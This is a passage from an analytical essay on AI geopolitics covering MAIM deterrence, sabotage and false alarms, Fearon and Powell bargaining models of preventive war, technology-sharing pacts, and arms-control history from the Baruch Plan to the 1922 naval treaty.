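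Hendrycks and colleagues prefer MAIM to a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They also reject an American project to build superintelligence first, which they expect China would try to stop. They fear that without some deterrent, governments might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid defeat. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic bomb test at three in a million.

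They recommend several ways to keep the stalemate from turning into war. Governments would state in advance which hostile acts they consider more serious than others. They would put large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres. The model for this is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

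However, that treaty helped keep cities exposed to retaliation, while Wohlstetter wanted the weapons themselves protected. A data centre running a superintelligence could be both a valuable economic asset, like a city, and a weapon. If it is mainly a weapon, leaving it exposed gives the other side a reason to strike first.

Mazarr makes a related objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay. He argues that the nuclear peace came from the certainty of retaliation, which made a first strike futile, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. The contrast is real, but it may not refute MAIM. A monopoly might be impossible to undo once North had it, so South would have to resist beforehand or not at all.

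### Would the threat work?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had earlier argued that the threat isn't credible because neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this in their original proposal, saying that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because covert and digital ones could do enough. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, but Iran went on enriching. If sabotage only delayed North's project, South would have to keep repeating it while North learned to prevent it.

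South would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that rivals can most easily track chips, computing power and data centres, although better algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. An intelligence agency might miss a similar breakthrough. It might also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance.

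False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and South's analysts flag 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects. Among 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two alarms in three would be false. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. If 12 laboratories were all harmless and the errors were independent, the analysts would have a 72 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm each time they assessed the group.

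With those figures, South should act on an alarm only if it thinks a successful bid by North would be at least three times as bad as the consequences of sabotage. A government that believes its survival is at stake may well think so, and would then attack knowing that the alarm was probably false.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day report whether a site was complying without revealing its secrets. AI Frontiers objects that such tools might not exist until after the critical stage of development. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so even with good inspectors there may be no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable.

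The threat may also encourage North to hurry. Mazarr argues that if North can get a superintelligence working before South attacks, it may be able to prevent the attack. Suppose South needs six weeks to notice a bid, confirm it and respond, and North needs ten weeks from the first visible sign until it can protect itself. South then has four weeks to spare. If AI assistance doubles North's pace, North needs only five weeks and South responds a week too late. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such a doubling is plausible.

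North might instead try to hide its work by spreading it over many sites or putting out false information that makes its progress look slower. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying the largest data centres would be slow, enormously expensive and open to sabotage during construction. This is a good answer while the most advanced AI needs huge concentrations of chips. It would be much weaker if development came to need less computing power or less centralization, which they accept may eventually happen.

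If both sides use sabotage, each has to guess how the other will respond. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. AI Frontiers warns of the kind of reciprocal fear Schelling described. Even the spying that MAIM requires could provoke a crisis, because a spy who learns how far a rival has progressed may also learn how to copy its work.

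The proposed remedy is an agreed scale of hostile acts, from espionage through covert and open sabotage to physical attack and wider war. This might keep South from mistaking a minor intrusion for the start of a war. But North doesn't have to retaliate at the same level, and it might think an attack on its most valuable data centre deserved a military response even if no one was hurt. Sabotage could also become routine if the rivals were confident it would stay limited, by the logic of Snyder's paradox.

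Mazarr proposes a different strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while improving their intelligence about it and investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, they would protect, disperse and duplicate critical systems so that neither could expect to get away with a sudden attack. This resembles Frelinger and Mueller's advice to prepare to survive whatever happens.

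The plan follows Wohlstetter's reasoning more closely than MAIM does, but it depends on gradual progress. Mazarr expects many of AI's advantages to take years to become usable power, because people must still test discoveries and manufacture products. The recent acceleration in AI research is a reason to doubt that it will take so long, although faster research doesn't remove every delay in building weapons or factories. If progress jumped suddenly, South might have promised not to interfere before it had finished making itself resilient.

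### Equal vulnerability without equal capability

MAIM relies on each rival being able to disable the other's AI project, and it doesn't require them to be level. If North is a year ahead but South can still disable North's project, North has reason to hold back. If they are level but only South's project can be disabled, North can stop South and continue alone.

| | Each can disable the other's project | Only South's project is exposed |
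|---|---|---|
| **North and South are level** | Each can stop the other's bid | North can stop South and continue |
| **North is far ahead** | South can still stop North's bid | South can neither catch up nor stop North |

MAIM is also meant to stop rivals from reaching superintelligence, not to help them live with it. If an outsider arranged for North and South to complete their projects in the same week, each would see the other approaching the point at which MAIM calls for sabotage. Neither would gain a monopoly, which would remove one reason to attack. But the danger of losing control would remain, and it would come from two projects instead of one.

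Sabotage may also be tempting near parity because it can put the attacker ahead. Losing two months of work would cut a 12-month lead for North to ten months, but if North and South were level, the same loss would put South two months ahead. South could describe the attack as self-defence while using it to win the race, and North would find it hard to tell which motive was real.

Parity can still help deterrence indirectly. AI might strengthen the leader's defences and expose its rival's weaknesses, so a large capability gap could end mutual vulnerability by leaving only the rival exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, which suggests that a smaller gap would give them less reason to sabotage each other. Both arguments are reasons to avoid a large gap, but neither requires North and South to be exactly level.

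Research on nuclear crises also suggests that survivable forces matter more than matching numbers. *Survivability not superiority* reanalyses earlier data on who prevailed in such crises. It finds too little evidence to link success with having the larger arsenal, but a consistent association between success and an assured second strike. The paper cautions that its dataset is too small to support strong conclusions, and winning a crisis is not the same as preventing one. But the result agrees with Wohlstetter's argument that deterrence depends on which forces survive an attack. Giving South submarines that North couldn't find would probably do more for deterrence than giving it North's latest model.

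## Bargaining while power shifts

Secure submarines might stop North and South from attacking each other, but the two would still have to settle who gets what from their AI. War destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so some division should leave both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the fact that wars still recur as the central puzzle about war.

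In his example, two players have to divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each player at least $31.

Unequal rivals can also both gain from a deal. If North has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, war is worth 60 per cent of the prize to North and 20 per cent to South. Both should prefer any deal that gives North between 60 and 80 per cent.

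### Why the deal can fail

One obstacle is private information. If both players are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. Talking can't always resolve this, because each gains from exaggerating its strength, and a state that explains how it would win may help its opponent stop it from winning. AI could make the problem worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

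But better information doesn't always help. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain of what he wanted and more certain that they would rather fight than grant it.

The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't commit to keeping it once it grows stronger. This can lead to a preventive attack, in which a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worth little, because Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy there once Russia was stronger. On Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms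 it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack.

Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, though he thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to his article, goes further. It argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

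### How large a shift a deal can survive

Suppose an outsider is helping South, so North is the declining side. North's chance of winning a war is p now and p′ in every later period. War would reduce North's payoff by a and South's by b, both measured as shares of everything at stake. The weight on the future is δ (delta). If δ is 0.9, this period accounts for a tenth of the total value and all later periods for the rest. Powell assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, but using a separate loss for each side simplifies the arithmetic without changing his reasoning.

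- If North fights now, it expects p − a.
- If North waits, the most South can give it in this period is everything there is, worth 1 − δ.
- From then on, South could get (1 − p′) − b by fighting and won't accept less. That leaves North at most p′ + b of the future, which is worth δ(p′ + b) today.

North therefore fights if p − a > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + b).

Let p = 0.7, a = b = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, so that fighting now is worth 0.6 to North.

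| North's later chance of winning | Most South can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | A deal is possible |
| 46% | 0.60 | Roughly break-even |
| 30% | 0.46 | North fights |

South would be willing to offer more in the last case, since war is worth only 0.2 to it. But North knows that South would break any promise to give more once it became stronger.

The formula shows when war is unavoidable, but war can also happen when its condition is not met. For North's total to reach the 0.64 that would keep it from attacking, South has to leave it 60 per cent of everything even after the two are level. If they split everything evenly once they were level, North could expect at most 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 and would attack. In Fearon's model, the rising side, here South, makes the demands and concedes only what it must. North would then get 40 per cent once the two were level, for a total of 0.46,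 and would attack even though its chance of winning was falling only to 50 per cent.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the fall from 70 to 30 per cent happens in four equal steps, one per period, a deal becomes just possible. South would have to give North everything for the first four periods and 40 per cent after that, which is worth about 0.606 to North. With three steps, South's best offer is worth about 0.563 to North, and North would fight. A decisive economic advantage of the kind Sytsma models builds up over years, which leaves time for such concessions, but a three-month sprint may be too short for them.

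A higher cost of war also makes a deal easier to reach. If war would cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.5 to North. South can offer 0.55 even with a fall to 30 per cent, so a deal is possible. This is another reason for North and South to have nuclear forces that can survive an attack.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works in much the same way. When North talks today, South gets the chance to strike first tomorrow, which is itself a shift in power. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and both sides are very patient, no deal can hold once a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. Two equally strong rivals can still pass that limit, because their relative power depends on who moves next. They would do so if each had a 63 per cent chance of winning when it attacked and a 37 per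 cent chance when the other did.

### Bringing a laggard level is a power shift

An outsider who helps South catch up gives North a reason to go to war before its lead disappears, as Russian growth did for Germany. The larger the lead the outsider wants to remove, the stronger that reason is. With the costs and weights above, levelling makes war unavoidable if North's present chance of winning is above 74 per cent.

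The timing of the outsider's help may therefore determine whether it prevents a war or starts one. Suppose North and South would have even chances in a war today, but North's chance will rise to 90 per cent when its AI is ready. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to South, and waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.28, so South has reason to attack. If the outsider helps South early enough to keep the chances even, neither side faces a decline. If the outsider waits until North has its 90 per cent chance, North can get 0.8 by fighting and at most 0.64 by letting South catch up, so North has reason to attack.

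Early help still deprives North of the advantage it expected. North has no reason to start a war with South over this, because it would have only an even chance of winning. But it might put pressure on the outsider, or find another supplier and hurry.

A rising state can also share its strength to avoid being attacked. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected gains of their own, which reduced their incentive to attack it. North could likewise let South have some of its technology before South felt driven to attack. Whether a transfer makes conflict less or more likely therefore depends on which side is about to lose ground.

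The risk of war also depends on whether concessions shift power gradually or in a jump. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have thought vital to Leningrad's defence. One of its main reasons was fear that he would use them to press for more, and a war with heavy losses followed. According to a result of Fearon's that Powell recounts, states can bargain over strategic territory without war if each small concession shifts military power only slightly. War can follow if one concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in power. Powell finds that if war destroys a fraction of the prize, the jump has to be fairly large to cause war. If that fraction is a fifth, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points.

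Some AI technology, such as research methods or a monthly quota of chips, can change hands gradually. A finished model is more like the mountain pass, because South could copy the whole file in an afternoon and North could not take it back.

A country's leaders may have different interests from the country itself. Powell shows that if victory would help a ruling faction stay in office, the faction may choose war over a deal that would benefit its country. Suppose the faction has a 50 per cent chance of keeping power after a deal and a 90 per cent chance after a victory, and that whichever faction is in power takes 90 per cent of the country's wealth. If the country has a 70 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only a tenth of the prize, no deal the rival would accept can satisfy the ruling faction. North's leaders might resist parity for similar reasons, even if their citizens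 would be safer with it.

### The American monopoly

The United States was in North's position from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs and expected the Soviet Union to build them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, which the United States had proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

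The United States never attacked, and its atomic monopoly was of limited use. In mid-1947 it had only about a dozen bombs. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its forces advancing into Western Europe. In the formula, p was therefore lower and a was higher than the word "monopoly" suggests.

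American leaders also misjudged how much time they had. In the summer of 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. A government can't act in time against a shift that comes four years earlier than it expects. Secret help, such as Theodore Hall's, is therefore less likely than an open transfer to provoke a preventive attack, but it also leaves the leader planning as though it were still ahead.

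The case is some comfort to people who worry that any leader about to lose its advantage will attack, but it is only one case. Besides the military difficulties, many Americans thought a surprise attack would be immoral, and nobody can tell which reason for not attacking was decisive.

The question came up again after both countries had the bomb. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying permanently ready to inflict greater losses than the enemy could. He feared that bearing this cost indefinitely would drive the country to war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment.

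Powell uses the letter to illustrate a second route to war, which doesn't require a shift in power. Deterrence works, but one side decides that paying for it forever is worse than trying to remove the threat. If both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war when fighting would destroy less than the two together spend on arms. Suppose a war would destroy 30 per cent of their combined resources. If each side spends 10 per cent of that combined total on arms, they spend 20 per cent together and peace can last. If staying level in AI raised each side's spending to 20 per cent, they would spend 40 per cent together, and at least one side would rather fight. A stable balance may therefore not last if it costs too much to maintain, though Eisenhower kept paying and did not attack.

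### Parity and war in the record

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether equal power keeps the peace. Balance-of-power theorists generally expect it to, because neither side can count on winning. Power-transition theorists think the most dangerous time is when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state.

Fearon's puzzle suggests that both may be wrong to focus on how evenly power is divided. If each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, evenly matched rivals can agree on any split that gives North 40 to 60 per cent. If North has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the range moves to 70 to 90 per cent but is just as wide. An expected change in the chances of winning can eliminate a deal, and such a change may happen as the rivals move towards parity or away from it.

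The historical evidence fits this moderately well. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared the strongest powers from 1860 to 1975, measuring power by national product. They found wars only in periods when one power was overtaking another, and in about half of those. The contrast is striking, but it rests on few cases, and recoding one or two could change the result noticeably.

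Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) covered a much larger sample: every pair of states in each year from 1816 to 1965, or about 200,000 observations. Bremer looked at which conditions made a war more likely to begin. Pairs in which one state was overwhelmingly stronger were less likely to go to war than more equal pairs, which counts against the idea that parity keeps the peace. But sharing a border mattered more than the balance of power, and some much weaker states may have avoided war by giving in to their neighbours.

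Neither design cleanly separates being equal from becoming equal, and neither measures what leaders expected. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to address the second problem in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) by estimating the shifts in power that states could have foreseen, rather than using the shifts that later occurred. They found that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger. Of the three studies, theirs gives the most direct statistical support for Powell's mechanism, because his declining state acts on a forecast.

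All these studies measure power by factors such as armies, industry and population, which usually change over years or decades. None includes a pair of states whose relative strength might reverse in a few months. If Powell is right about speed, these studies may understate the danger in AI, but the data cannot confirm this extrapolation from his theory.

### Paying with technology

If North fears that South will act before North's AI is ready, it could offer South a share of the technology. That can leave North worse off even when it gives up nothing it needs. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a technology leader and a laggard who divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. With some probability they remain at peace and each consumes what it made. Otherwise they use their weapons to compete for everything they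 have both produced. Better technology makes the laggard more productive, which raises total output, but both countries then put more resources into weapons.

These figures illustrate the result in the simplest case, where conflict is certain and each side's share of the goods equals its share of the weapons. North can produce 10 units of weapons or goods.

| South's capacity | North's weapons | South's weapons | What North ends up with |
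|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If South starts at 1, raising it to North's level lowers North's payoff from 5.4 to 5. If South starts at 2, North gains by raising it to 10 but loses if South can absorb only enough to reach 4. This matches the finding by Camacho and colleagues that a leader has reason to block a transfer when the gap is large, conflict is likely and the laggard can't make full use of the technology. They call the result a "low-technology trap" because starting far behind keeps the laggard behind.

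They also looked at patents that crossed borders between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Where there was conflict, technology moved from leaders to laggards less often than in other directions, and even less often when the gap was large or the laggard was less able to absorb technology. But patents are public, and governments keep their most sensitive military technology secret, so the findings probably apply more to ordinary commerce than to decisive AI.

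North might share more willingly if it got something in return. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The leader shares its other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because either side can end it and start racing again.

Money seems a simpler payment, but a side that stops work in exchange for it may lose the leverage it needs to get paid. Suppose South is three months behind and has a 25 per cent chance of overtaking North in a race. North will pay a lot to avoid that risk. If South then stops work for a year while North continues, South will be 15 months behind and might have only a 1 per cent chance, so North will have little reason to pay. South can foresee this and refuse to stop. It could ask for all the money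 in advance, but then North would worry that South would take it and keep working.

Sharing technology avoids this by keeping South from falling further behind. If North passes on older discoveries as fast as it makes new ones, South is still three months behind after a year and still has its 25 per cent chance. North has to keep its promise because South can still punish North for breaking it.

For the same reason, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. In the next example, winning the race is worth 100. South gets 35 from the pact. If it races, it gets a chance at the 100, plus 5 from other uses of its research. North loses 15 under the pact. In a race, it would lose 10 through accidents and haste, and it would also risk losing the race.

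| South's chance in a race | What racing is worth to South | What a race would cost North | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (just behind) | 45 | 50 | South refuses the pact |
| 20% (some way behind) | 25 | 30 | Both accept |
| 2% (far behind) | 7 | 12 | North refuses the pact |

With these figures, the pact works if South's chance is between 5 and 30 per cent. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, a race can be avoided only within such a middle range. They also find that the bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly, which is encouraging because some cheating seems inevitable.

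An outsider who made North and South equally capable would destroy this bargain. Neither would have older discoveries to offer the other, and each would have too good a chance of winning to give up. The pact requires South to be close enough to threaten North but far enough behind to prefer the pact to a race.

The bargain also becomes harder to sustain as development nears its end. South has agreed not to build the most dangerous technology, but North may still build it. If that technology is decisive, South can no longer threaten to resume the race once North succeeds. South will anticipate this, so shortly beforehand it will be in a position similar to that of a declining state in Powell's model. The bargain therefore seems better suited to a long period of development, or to technology that is valuable but not decisive, unless North can also reassure South about how it will act afterwards.

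### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could give that reassurance. They define "trampling" as using AI to threaten another country's survival. Restraint means deciding not to trample rivals even after acquiring AI that would make it easy. The United States would keep its lead and try to make it less frightening, rather than preserve a balance.

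Promises are hard to make credible for two reasons. The power-shift problem is that AI may weaken the incentives that back a promise today. A fine that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times over. The type-shift problem is that the people in charge may be replaced or change their minds. Rivals might believe that the present American government does not want to dominate them and still fear what it, or its successor, would want once domination became possible.

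One method is to "tie hands" by making a promise that would be damaging to break. A president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would hold the United States to it. But an aggressive government that valued domination at 40 and would lose only 5 by breaking its word could make the same vow and break it once its AI was ready. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish such behaviour in later dealings, which a dominant country might no longer need.

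They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Some are institutional, such as changing how officials may use AI inside government or who holds war powers. Others would write respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models, or use hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities. The most speculative include escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically. A guarantee that removed the option of trampling would deal with both problems, since it wouldn't depend on what anyone later wanted. But it is hard to show a rival that every copy of an AI has the restriction, because some copies could be hidden.

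Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain America was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wanted to use it, but they think real rivals will be much less certain. Suppose South thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that North will get it if it is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that North would then trample South. The combined risk is 6 per cent. If North's promises halve only the last figure, the risk falls to 3 per cent. If South would go to war over a 5 per cent risk but not over a 3 per cent one, the promises prevent a war even though they are far from fully convincing. A rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promises have to last only until then.

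Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, which would directly address Powell's problem. But North and South need the commitment before either has an AI that could help them make it.

### How likely is an attack over AI?

Researchers disagree widely about this. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would see a rival's superintelligence project as an existential threat requiring military intervention. In their literature survey, Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and RAND's Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

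Powell's formula helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose again that South has an even chance in a war now and will have a 10 per cent chance once North's AI is ready. If war reduces each side's payoff by only 0.1, South gets 0.4 by fighting and at most 0.28 by waiting, so it attacks. If both have nuclear weapons and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.3, South gets 0.2 by fighting and up to 0.46 by waiting. It therefore waits, because it will still be able to hurt North later and so can still demand a reasonable share.

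That changes if North's AI would also protect North from retaliation. North would then lose nothing by fighting a later war, and waiting would be worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 to South, slightly less than the 0.2 it gets by fighting now. South would have reason to attack even at the risk of nuclear war. So the likelihood of a preventive attack depends heavily on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, or at least whether South's leaders believed it could. Fearon's argument that it probably can't is therefore also a reason to think preventive war is less likely. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

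Limited sabotage complicates this argument because it is much less risky than war. South might never bomb North's data centres to prevent a possible loss of influence, but it might well damage them covertly. If sabotage only delayed North's project, though, South would soon face the same decline again. The delay would help South most if South used it to catch up or to reach an agreement that North could not later escape.

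## Arms control that tried to fix or share power

Governments have often tried to write arms agreements that a stronger rival could not later escape. They negotiated over battleships in 1922, atomic bombs in 1946, missiles in 1972 and missile defences in 1986. Such agreements are rare, although they could save both sides a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this rarity as the same puzzle Fearon found in war, since rivals could agree on whatever balance of power an arms race would produce without racing.

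### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give up America's atomic monopoly on certain conditions. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and own or manage every dangerous atomic plant. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, and countries would be equal in that none would have a bomb.

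Baruch thought this would make cheating easy to see, because if only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant in other hands would be a clear warning. A government might still seize one of the Authority's plants, and he estimated that it could then build a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. This is breakout time, the time a party that breaks an agreement needs to gain a decisive lead. He wanted swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

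The plan drew on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the committee wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world in a "strategic balance". If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would have far more of them than its rivals. But breakout times could still have differed. If the United States, which already knew how to make bombs, needed six months and the Soviet Union needed 12, the United States would have regained its monopoly for six months.

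The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle. One of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey uranium and thorium supplies, including Soviet ones. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the controls and punishments were working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn Soviet secrets in the early stages and then withdraw, having given up little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same complaint in 1946, saying that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both immediately.

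The United States would also have revealed some secrets early, though it would still have given up its bombs last. The Acheson–Lilienthal *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) suggested at least four points at which the United States could release information, beginning with what other governments needed to judge whether the plan would work.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech and reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament first. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed a complete ban on atomic weapons, with existing ones destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have given up its bombs before there was a system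 to check that the Soviet Union wasn't making its own.

Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, dismissed the offer as disingenuous in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and thought it obscured the basic issue, inspection. That July, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he objected that the American approach would postpone a ban indefinitely, because the ban had to wait for a complete system of control.

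Either order requires the side that moves first to trust the other. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each country. The Soviet Union has 5 without an agreement, but only 3 if it reveals its secrets and the United States then withdraws, so it should go first if it thinks the United States is at least 29 per cent likely to finish. The United States has 6 without an agreement, but only 1 if it destroys its bombs and the Soviet Union then keeps inspectors out, so it would need to be at least 56 per cent sure that the Soviet Union would finish. Smaller, alternating steps would reduce what either side could lose at once, although no government can take back a revealed secret.

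The Soviet position softened in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A few weeks earlier, a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented them from going further.

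A fairer order of concessions would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe add that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. The episode shows how the order of concessions can give each side a reason to refuse, but not that either side would have accepted a fairer order.

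### What inspectors see

A state can prove its honesty by letting a rival inspect it, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals fail to agree. Coe and Vaynman argue that agreement is difficult because of what else the inspectors learn. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also finds out how to attack the base. Inspection must be thorough enough to catch cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. These two requirements may conflict.

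With the payoffs used earlier for sabotage, South will keep an agreement worth 10 to each side if North detects cheating at least 20 per cent of the time. Suppose attacking an uninspected South is worth 6 to North, and each percentage point of detection adds 0.1 to that value. North then prefers the agreement until detection reaches 40 per cent, so any level between 20 and 40 per cent satisfies both sides.

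If each point adds 0.3 instead, South can safely allow only about 13 per cent, so no level works. A more decisive weapon can also leave no workable level. If successful cheating were worth 40 to South, the minimum would rise to 79 per cent, as it did for sabotage, far above the 40 per cent South could safely allow in the original example.

In Coe and Vaynman's more detailed model, rivals could always find an acceptable deal if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, however great the temptation to cheat. A deal is impossible only when inspection would also reveal other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect this problem to be worst when a weapon is small, resembles civilian goods or shares a building with things its owner needs to hide.

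Their clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction happened at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to organize his overthrow. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons.

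The trade-off also fits much of the record among great powers. (Zaidi and Dafoe are the ones who apply it to 1946.)

| Weapons | Could rivals monitor them without inspectors? | What inspectors might have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, through spies and the press | Not an issue | Agreement |
| Aircraft and armies, between the wars | No | Britain's low stocks, American defences in the Philippines | No agreement |
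| Atomic mines and plants, 1946 | No | Soviet uranium and research | No agreement |
| Missile silos and submarines, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not an issue | Agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No | Little, once negotiators had narrowed the inspections | Agreement |

Britain was unusual in fearing what inspections would show its friends. It had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers worried that the French would see how little the promise was worth.

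The 1987 treaty, which abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, shows that careful design can sometimes ease the problem. American officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but then realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories, so they proposed access to a single production site instead. The Soviet site made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so American engineers devised a sensor for the factory gate that could detect the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted one. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides knew that some cheating might escape notice but thought the inspections were good enough.

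### Battleships at five to three

When the naval powers met in Washington in November 1921, Britain had the largest fleet, the United States had the biggest building programme, and Japan was straining to keep up. The treaty they signed in February 1922 limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. Rivals could count each other's battleships without inspectors because the ships took years to build in open shipyards.

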